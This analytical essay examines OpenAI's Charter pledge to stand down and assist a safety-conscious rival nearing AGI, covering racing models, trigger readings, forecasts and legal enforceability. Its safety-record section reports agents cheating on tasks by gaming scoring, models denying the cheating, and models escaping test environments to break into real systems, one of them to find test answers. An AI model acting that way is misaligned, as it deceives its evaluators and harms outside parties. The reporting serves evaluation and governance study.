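*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to separate the motives for racing. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others, and 0.0025 from impatience.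 Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%.

This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions, so it supports Brockman less strongly than it seems to. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. His labs also place no value on the revenue they earn along the way. Real companies do, so a real leader would probably slow down less than Gan's labs if its rivals quit.

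### The developers that keep racing

If OpenAI left the race, other developers would remain. Suppose that, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.3 ahead of a third developer, and enmity is 0.8. When OpenAI leaves, the third developer becomes the runner-up, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.375. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 62.5%, which is a modest improvement. If OpenAI had been third, its departure would have changed nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up.

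Helping the leader could reduce the risk more than standing down alone. If OpenAI's staff and chips raised the leader's capability by another 0.3, its lead would be 0.6, its safety 0.75 and the chance of disaster 25%. In this example, making the leader faster also makes it safer, because a bigger lead leaves more room for precautions. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a faster leader's capability can get further ahead of its safety. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the third developer is.

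Gan found a bigger benefit from having fewer labs. The chance of catastrophe is 81% with four or five labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. But a common rule that slows all the labs lowers it to 6%, so one lab's exit is a poor substitute for a general agreement. If a lab slows down without leaving, the others may slow down too or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

Donated safety research can also lose some of its value while a race continues. Gan considered a case where safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the three labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the extra safety by speeding up, so it would fall only to 66%.

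Whether it is wise to give the leader more resources also depends on how many rivals remain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm races "because other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would hit it anyway.

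In this model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer. That suggests OpenAI should be more willing to hand over its chips if most other developers have already left the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about setting an example, because they expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. They count consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances, but their model is about speed and safety. A single project would raise other concerns, such as how much power it would hold.

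### The race before the trigger

The pledge doesn't directly limit how fast developers can go before it is triggered. This may not matter much if most of the danger comes late. Gan's baseline puts three-quarters of the hazard in the last three of the 18 months before AI surpasses top human experts. But safety knowledge takes time to build up, so developers that rush through the earlier years will have less of it when they reach the dangerous stage.

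The pledge might even make the earlier race worse, because it can make being in front when the trigger comes more valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and no pledge, the leader gets 0.25 and the runner-up gets 0.05, so being ahead is worth 0.20. Now suppose that whichever developer is behind must stand down, but both still hate losing. The leader can be perfectly safe and gets 1, while the runner-up gets 0.2. Being ahead is then worth 0.80, four times as much.

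| | OpenAI's gain from being ahead | Its rival's gain from being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge, e = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both must stand down, e = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only OpenAI must stand down, e = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Low enmity on both sides, e = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A mutual pledge leaves both developers better off at the last stage, so it could still be worthwhile, but it gives them more reason to cut corners before then. Developers that don't mind who wins have no such extra incentive (bottom row). At least in this example, goodwill is therefore better than a binding promise between enemies.

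The third row is closest to the actual situation, because only OpenAI is known to have made the promise. OpenAI would have little incentive to race for the lead, and its rival's incentive would be almost five times as large as before. These figures leave out the promised help, and being ahead is worth even more if the leader also receives OpenAI's researchers and chips.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It recommends prize sharing, together with legal liability, as a way out. A runner-up that will get a share of the profits has less reason to fight for first place. OpenAI's pledge does not specify what the company that stands down to help would receive, although the case-by-case agreements it describes could include a share.

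### Hidden progress and false claims

A leader that can make OpenAI stand down by announcing that it is close to AGI has a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI would then give up its own work for a project that might be years from AGI, and a third developer might overtake them both. OpenAI, in turn, is tempted to insist that the leader is not close yet.

Developers know much more about their own unreleased models than outsiders do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that secretly races while the other paces builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before anyone notices, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the lag is one year, the secret racer gains half a year of full-speed progress. Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is low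 and survives any lag when the hazard is high enough. In between, if the hazard is also below a ceiling, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

Such evaluators could also check a leader's claim to be close, and would be just as useful for checking that OpenAI had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops is at a disadvantage until its rival notices, so each firm would like to stop second. If the firms have too little trust that their rival is rational, they race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can backfire when trust is middling, because each firm then loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

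OpenAI's pledge avoids part of this problem, since OpenAI promised to stop without asking the leader to stop too. But the leader still has to know that OpenAI has stopped. If it cannot verify OpenAI's announcement, a cautious leader will go on treating OpenAI as a competitor and keep its safety as low as before.

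## What would trigger the pledge, and has it been triggered?

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions of its pledge, and whether any rival has depends on how a single sentence is interpreted. By late 2026, a generous reader could make a respectable case that Anthropic had met them, but a strict reader could reject that case on several points, most easily by asking for evidence that Anthropic is closer to AGI than OpenAI is.

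The pledge applies only if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A reckless project with a 90% chance of building AGI next year would not trigger it.

### Aligned with whose values?

OpenAI did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project has to share, but the obvious candidates are those in its Charter. OpenAI wrote there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and that it would use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. On this reading, a rival with the same broad aim qualifies even if it disagrees with OpenAI about nearly everything else. Anthropic would have a good claim because it is a public benefit corporation and has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google would have a weaker claim because it is an ordinary company, but OpenAI can hardly disqualify a rival for having shareholders, since outsiders and employees own about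 three-quarters of OpenAI's business.

A narrower reading is that OpenAI's leaders have to trust the people in charge of the other project. No amount of careful testing at DeepMind, for instance, would have answered Brockman and Sutskever's fear of an AGI dictatorship. OpenAI could use personal distrust to rule out almost anyone. Altman and Amodei's history, including the dispute over Microsoft's veto, would not help Anthropic.

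AI researchers also use "value alignment" for the technical problem of getting an AI system to act on human values. If OpenAI meant it that way, whether a project qualifies depends more on how its models behave than on what its owners intend. A government lab with obedient models and authoritarian aims would pass this technical test but fail the Charter's test.

Even people who want AGI to benefit everyone disagree about what that requires. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill that would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing". OpenAI could treat the bill as a sign of bad values or as an ordinary policy disagreement, and nothing in the Charter would settle which it was.

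### How careful is "safety-conscious"?

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". He adds that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. The company he describes qualifies as "safety-conscious" if the term means more careful than the competition, but not if it means careful enough to build AGI without a disaster.

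The relative standard fits the purpose of the pledge better. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race, and if somebody is going to win anyway, it is better for the most careful developer to win with time to spare. But OpenAI might sensibly set a higher bar for giving the leader computing power than for sharing safety research with it. Sharing research can do little harm even if the leader is inadequate, while giving such a leader more computing power could bring a disaster sooner.

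A company's effort on safety can also differ from its results. It might spend heavily on safety, publish its failures and still produce models that break into other people's computers, while another company might have well-behaved models partly by luck. The word "conscious" suggests that OpenAI had effort in mind, but everyone else would care about results.

### Companies, governments and foreign labs

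OpenAI's pledge uses the word "project", which is broader than "company" and could include a government program, a university consortium or several companies working together. Brockman had imagined OpenAI becoming a government project, so he probably did not mean to exclude such projects. The pledge also does not mention nationality, so a Chinese lab could qualify on the wording alone. OpenAI could still reject it over values or safety, and the American government might object to OpenAI helping it.

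The word is also hard to apply to a large company. If Google DeepMind came close to AGI, it is unclear whether OpenAI would be assisting a research lab or the advertising and cloud business that owns it. Staff lent to the lab might work only on safety, but money or chips would free up Google's resources for other uses, including competing with OpenAI's remaining products.

OpenAI pledged to assist "this project", in the singular, and did not explain what it would do if two rivals qualified. It could help whichever came close first, whichever is closest now, or whichever it trusts most. A bad choice could make the leader less safe. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 sets its safety at 0.25. If OpenAI helps the runner-up and cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125. Helping the leader is therefore better in this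 model, but OpenAI might reasonably prefer a slightly slower project with much better values. It could also ask the two to join forces first, though that would be a far bigger undertaking than anything in the pledge.

### How close is "close"?

OpenAI's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, gives a probability and a timeframe but no technical milestones. OpenAI could also use a different threshold, such as 30% if the race looked vicious or 80% if the rival seemed to be taking its time.

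Someone first has to decide what would count as AGI. The Charter's definition refers to "most economically valuable work". A system that could do every office job but could not fix a roof or nurse a patient would easily qualify if "work" means mainly what people do at computers, but it might fall short if physical work counts.

"Success" is ambiguous too. It could mean building AGI, or building AGI that goes well for humanity, which is how OpenAI describes its mission. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a 60% chance that the result is safe if it does. Its chance of success is above one-half under the first meaning but only 42% under the second. Under the second meaning, a more dangerous leading project is therefore less likely to trigger the pledge.

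The chance that at least one project builds AGI is higher than the chance that a particular project does, and people often confuse the two. If three projects each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years, there is a 78% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.6³), yet none of them meets OpenAI's example trigger. The gap is smaller in practice because developers use similar methods and chips, so their chances rise and fall together. Still, a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not enough to show that a particular rival is close.

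A rival's odds of success can also fall, for example from 55% in March to 45% in June after a failed training run. OpenAI did not say whether it could then start competing again, and after a full merger it would no longer have its own project.

### Ahead by how much?

The words "before we do" can attach to two different parts of the sentence. A rival might have to come close to AGI before OpenAI comes close. Or it might only have to come close before OpenAI has built AGI. These made-up odds of building AGI within two years show how much depends on the choice, counting anything above 50% as close:

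| Rival's odds | OpenAI's odds | Did the rival come close before OpenAI came close? | Did the rival come close before OpenAI built AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 55% | Only if it passed 50% first | Yes |
| 55% | 70% | Probably not | Yes |
| 40% | 20% | No | No |

In the third row, the broader reading would require OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that is behind it. That makes little sense, because Brockman described the pledge as helping the team in front, so most readers will assume the rival has to be ahead.

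It is unclear how far ahead the other company must be. OpenAI could naturally read the pledge as excluding a lead of a few weeks, since both companies would then be close. Under that reading, it would keep racing when standing down would help most, because narrow leads make a race dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.05 lowers the leader's safety to about 0.06, while a leader that is 0.8 ahead can be perfectly safe without any pledge.

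### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival had met these conditions. By default, the decision falls to OpenAI's own leadership, which has an interest in the answer. OpenAI also gave no method for estimating the odds and did not promise to make or publish an estimate. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has considered Anthropic and concluded that it does not meet the conditions, or has never considered it.

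OpenAI was more careful about defining a trigger when money was at stake. Its agreements with Microsoft long included a clause that, as Willison describes it, would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to decide when that had happened. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it can be checked against financial figures. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026.

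The pledge's promise to "assist" is just as vague, and the case-by-case agreements meant to define it need a willing partner. Amodei turned down a merger in 2023 and might turn down help as well, perhaps because he would not want a competitor's staff near Anthropic's models. OpenAI could still keep its promise to stop competing by ending its own AGI work. The wording leaves unclear whether it would have to do so at once or could keep training models during negotiations, which might take up much of the two years.

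OpenAI could have avoided forecasting by tying the pledge to its own behavior. For example, it could have promised to approach the leader as soon as it was about to shorten a safety test because of a rival. OpenAI knows its own reasons better than it knows another company's odds of success, and this condition more directly addresses the fear of a race. But outsiders would find it even harder to check.

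### The March 2026 argument

daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes a March 2026 post by a blogger who argued that OpenAI had already met the trigger in its charter. Altman's predicted time to AGI had shortened to roughly two years, and OpenAI's best GPT models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The blogger concluded that OpenAI should stop competing, and cited the mismatch between its charter and its conduct as evidence of how far economic incentives had pulled it from its founding ideals.

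The appeal to Altman's own timeline is the best part of this argument. If Altman tells the public that AGI is about two years away, he can't easily argue that it is too distant for the pledge to matter. And if OpenAI is two years from AGI and a rival is ahead, the rival should be less than two years away.

This only works if the rival is closer to AGI, and the Arena rankings cannot establish that. People who vote on chatbot answers reward clarity, tone and correctness on the questions they ask. AGI as the Charter defines it would have to do most of the economy's work with little supervision, and a chatbot that voters like might be unable to run a small project for a week. Arena's public rankings also provide little information about unreleased models, which would matter most near the end of a race.

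Even a perfect ranking of models' answers would not settle whether the pledge had been triggered. A small lead might not count as coming close to building AGI "before we do", and it could vanish with the next release. With both Anthropic and Google ahead, OpenAI would also have had to choose which one to assist. A ranking of answers also doesn't measure whether a company is value-aligned or safety-conscious. In March, the blogger therefore had a good case that OpenAI was behind in one popular ranking, but a much weaker case that the pledge required it to help a competitor.

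### The odds in late 2026

Two forecasts from 2026 differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project published its update in November. The Forecasting Research Institute collected answers in April and May for its regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public.

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
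| System | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Forecast | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Assumption | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

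In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them expected it in 2027. Their separate methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, all less than two years away.

By these estimates, the chance that someone builds AGI by November 2028 is probably above 50%. The 35–65% range covers only the roughly 14 months to the end of 2027, so the chance over the full two years should be higher. The system being forecast is also more capable, at least at office work, than the Charter requires AGI to be.

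The no-slowdown assumption weakens this somewhat. Suppose the chance of AGI within two years is 65% if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay AGI beyond those two years. The overall chance is then about 46%, just below the threshold in OpenAI's example. A successful pacing agreement could therefore keep the pledge from taking effect.

The panel's answer is a clear no. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, assuming that happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, and the chance by late 2028 must be lower still. (Multiplying medians is crude, but no better method would lift the result anywhere near one-half.)

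The panel's definition is stricter than the Charter's because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, not just most valuable work. Its forecasts may also be out of date. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

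The AI Futures Project had newer evidence, but it changed its mind quickly. In its most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, it had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now thinks it is. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. They also want an industry-wide pause, though that is no reason to dismiss their numbers. Giving the two groups equal weight would probably produce a probability just below one-half. To conclude that the odds meet the pledge's condition, OpenAI would have to trust the AI Futures Project noticeably more than the panel.

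### Is Anthropic ahead of OpenAI?

The AI Futures Project's biggest piece of evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This is the best public evidence that any rival of OpenAI is close to AGI, but it describes Anthropic's speed, not its position, and OpenAI's research may have accelerated just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,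 so the result measures the models' ability, not what customers can do with them.

These results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. METR's time horizon for the Mythos preview, from May, is about software tasks, its November estimate is about a company's pace of research, and AISI's test is about hacking. None of the three covers Google. The results are consistent with either Anthropic or OpenAI leading, so they don't show that a rival has come close "before we do". A fair comparison would test every developer's best unreleased model on the same long and varied tasks.

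OpenAI would have trouble making that comparison. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI is one of those developers, so Anthropic has reason to withhold the evidence OpenAI would need to judge Anthropic's progress. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

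An evaluator with access like METR's to several developers might get around this problem by announcing whether any of them had passed 50%, without revealing why. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. OpenAI would need to agree in advance to accept the evaluator's verdict.

### Who has the better safety record?

There is more evidence about safety, and no single company does best on all of it. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives most of the results below. The figure for Gemini 4 Neon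 comes from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI has the best score here, which weakens the case for it to stand down for a more careful rival. But AISI had found the opposite order in July, when it tested five older models on hacking tasks. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reported that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The two tests used different models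 and tasks, so OpenAI may have improved or the tests may reward different habits.

Cheating on small tasks could be a warning about bigger ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes that connection in its headline, and InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But these percentages describe models, and a company whose models rarely cheat can still have poor plans for AGI.

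Anthropic's record on more serious incidents is mixed. AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly connected the models to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

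Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that turned out to matter. After finding the fourth incident in August, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as bad, and notified everyone affected. The search and disclosure count in Anthropic's favor if "safety-conscious" refers to effort, but the incidents count against it if the term refers to results. OpenAI can't claim a clean record either, since in July its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test.

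METR's judgment is the most relevant to AGI because it concerns misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

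That is close to a direct no on the absolute standard. A project whose safety depends on its models' limited abilities becomes less safe as it approaches AGI, which is when OpenAI would be helping it. However, the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. If so, Anthropic was further along than it had recognized, which strengthens the case that it is close but weakens the case that it is careful.

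These tests provide less evidence in Google's favor. Gemini 4 Neon cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Single attempts to get its help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading Chinese developers would also struggle to make their case. Z.ai's open model was among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test, along with Moonshot's and Nvidia's.

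### Which readings give yes

Anthropic is therefore the strongest candidate, and the table applies each part of the pledge to it.

| Part of the pledge | Reading that gives yes | Reading that gives no or leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| "Value-aligned" | Shares the Charter's aim of benefiting everyone | Has leaders whom OpenAI's leaders trust: open at best |
| "Safety-conscious" | Works harder on safety than most rivals | Can rule out dangerous misalignment: no |
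| "Project" | Any organization building AGI | None that excludes Anthropic |
| "Comes close" | Over 50% within two years, on the AI Futures Project's forecast | Over 50% within two years, on the expert panel's forecast: no |
| "Before we do" | Comes close before OpenAI has built AGI | Is clearly ahead of OpenAI: open |

If everything in the middle column is correct, OpenAI should already be negotiating with Anthropic. That conclusion depends on a forecast many experts would reject, and on a reading of "before we do" that might require OpenAI to help a company it is beating. The more sensible reading requires Anthropic to be ahead. On that reading, there is too little public evidence to conclude that the pledge has been triggered, or for OpenAI to say with any confidence that it hasn't.

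## Can anyone hold OpenAI to it?

Probably nobody can force OpenAI to stand down for a rival. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest, because OpenAI made commitments to them in October 2025 so that they would not oppose its restructuring. The commitment about the Charter is worded so loosely that OpenAI may have agreed only to keep the Charter on its website.

### When the Charter came before profit

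OpenAI's oldest legal duty comes from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI policy groups, relied on this language when it criticized the restructuring in *An Open Letter*.

This purpose is too broad to settle whether OpenAI has to help a competitor. The Charter had firmer backing in the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, a contract that covered every investor and employee. The agreement put the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this provision in a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general.

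An investor who lost money because OpenAI stood down would therefore have had little ground for complaint. The attorneys general could also enforce the duty, at least in principle, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit company directly. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the agreement only ranked the Charter above profit. The board could still have decided that no rival met the conditions for standing down, and a court would have been reluctant to overrule it.

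OpenAI's lawyers put less emphasis on the Charter when they defended the restructuring. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they assured California that investors knew the "duty to [the] mission" came before profit. They were quoting the operating agreement, but they replaced its mention of the Charter's principles with an ellipsis, possibly for brevity. They also wrote that many potential investors had stayed away because of OpenAI's unusual structure.

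An ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) would have given the pledge much less protection. Its directors must balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders, and only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in 2025 that no court had ever held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission.

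### What OpenAI agreed with California

The attorneys general wanted more than the default. California's Rob Bonta investigated for a year and a half and announced that he had won concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The terms are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), dated October 27, 2025. These paragraphs bear on the pledge:

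| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" | The only mention of the Charter |
| 7 | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" | The nonprofit can block most mergers |
| 8 | On safety and security, PBC directors may consider only the mission | May keep investors' losses out of the decision |
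| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | Might let the nonprofit provide some help itself |
| 17 | The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | A natural place to explain the pledge |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control | California can examine a merger in advance |
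| 24 | A San Francisco court settles disputes | California has somewhere to sue |

"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a startup finance term that usually covers a merger in which the existing owners lose control, or a sale of nearly everything the company has.

Paragraphs 7 and 19 were meant to keep investors from taking the business away from the nonprofit. They let the nonprofit refuse a merger and give California time to object to one, but neither can use them to force a merger. They could even slow OpenAI down if it wanted to keep its promise fully by merging. A 21-day delay would be tolerable, since it is short compared with the two years in OpenAI's example of a trigger. OpenAI probably wouldn't need approval or have to give notice to stop training new models, share safety research or lend a few researchers.

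Paragraph 13 is more promising than it looks, because the nonprofit's board decides if the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what the nonprofit needs. A determined board might ask for safety researchers and tools and use them to help the leading project. But any access to OpenAI's research has to preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, so the board couldn't simply give the research away.

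None of these paragraphs protects the text of the pledge. Paragraph 19 requires notice of some changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the PBC's certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI might be able to rewrite the pledge without asking the nonprofit or telling California. Bonta's office could reply that OpenAI had agreed to publish the Charter as it stood in October 2025. Paragraph 4 identifies the Charter by its web address, which allows either argument.

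### Delaware's stronger verb

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate statement of no objection. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in its summary of her conditions that the PBC's mission would include "using the principles" in the Charter. Using principles requires more of a company than "publishing" them. It would be hard to claim that OpenAI was using them if its directors had never discussed the pledge while a rival pulled ahead.

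However, the difference may exist only in the press release. When Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance, it cited Delaware's paragraph 3 and California's paragraph 4 together, as a single commitment to publish the Charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office gave better evidence that Delaware wanted more than publication, telling the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

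### Publish it or follow it?

Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that the attorneys general had made the PBC adopt the Charter, and that OpenAI had therefore recommitted itself to the pledge. It repeated this reading in September 2026. On a narrower reading, OpenAI only has to keep the Charter published.

The coalition's own work partly supports the narrower reading. In its compliance table, the coalition describes the obligation as publishing the Charter and marks OpenAI "compliant" because the Charter is still online. It also acknowledged in 2025 that the pledge would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and that it wasn't there. So even the people who read the agreements most generously don't think the agreements made the pledge an enforceable duty.

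But the narrower reading, under which OpenAI only has to publish the Charter, makes half of paragraph 4 pointless. The paragraph also says that the Charter describes the principles the PBC "will use", and Bonta's office wrote that it was relying on OpenAI's statements when it agreed not to object. If OpenAI had privately abandoned those principles, it would have given the state a false description of how it planned to operate.

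A court would most likely take a middle position. It could find that OpenAI has to take the Charter seriously when it makes decisions, but doesn't have to carry out every sentence. The board would still have to consider whether a rival had met the trigger, and have reasons if it decided that none had. The Delaware lawyer's remark would not help much in California, because the parties agreed in paragraph 25 that they had no understandings beyond the written terms.

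OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by writing the pledge into its certificate of incorporation. It could also put the pledge in its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety document it wrote to comply with SB 53, a California AI law. Under that law, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that does not follow its own framework. A fine that size would be minor for OpenAI, but it would be clear that the state could bring the case.

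### Is standing down a safety decision?

If standing down is a matter of "safety and security", paragraph 8 forbids OpenAI's directors to consider the "pecuniary interests of stockholders". If it is an ordinary business decision, they have to weigh those interests, and shareholders would lose an enormous amount if OpenAI stood down.

The Charter lists the pledge under "Long-term safety", so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue later that whether to honor it was really a business decision. However, paragraph 8 covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and in a late race much of the danger might come from another developer's model. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which has an approval right over the PBC's safety decisions, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. Merging with a competitor or lending it staff is quite different from that work.

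OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain pointed this out when it asked OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's rights. It may make sense to split the pledge in two. Stopping the training of more capable models because a race has become dangerous looks like a safety decision. The terms of a merger or a license look more like a business decision, and shareholders' interests could count again when OpenAI negotiates what it will receive for its help.

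The committee can also halt a model's release. That would take OpenAI out of part of the market, but the company could keep training, and the halt would not assist anyone.

Even a board that cares only about the mission might refuse to stand down. Its directors could sincerely believe that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead, and they could cite the Charter's commitment to staying at the cutting edge. Paragraph 8 removes the financial excuse for refusing but leaves this one, which directors of a company that considers itself unusually responsible will find easy to believe.

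### The pledge that was not deleted

The pledge was still on OpenAI's Charter page in a copy from August 16, 2026, and the coalition found it there in September. Some reports in April had given the impression that it was gone. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* described the pledge as "removed entirely from the 2026 version". Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* also treated Altman's new principles as a revision of the Charter, but they were a separate document.

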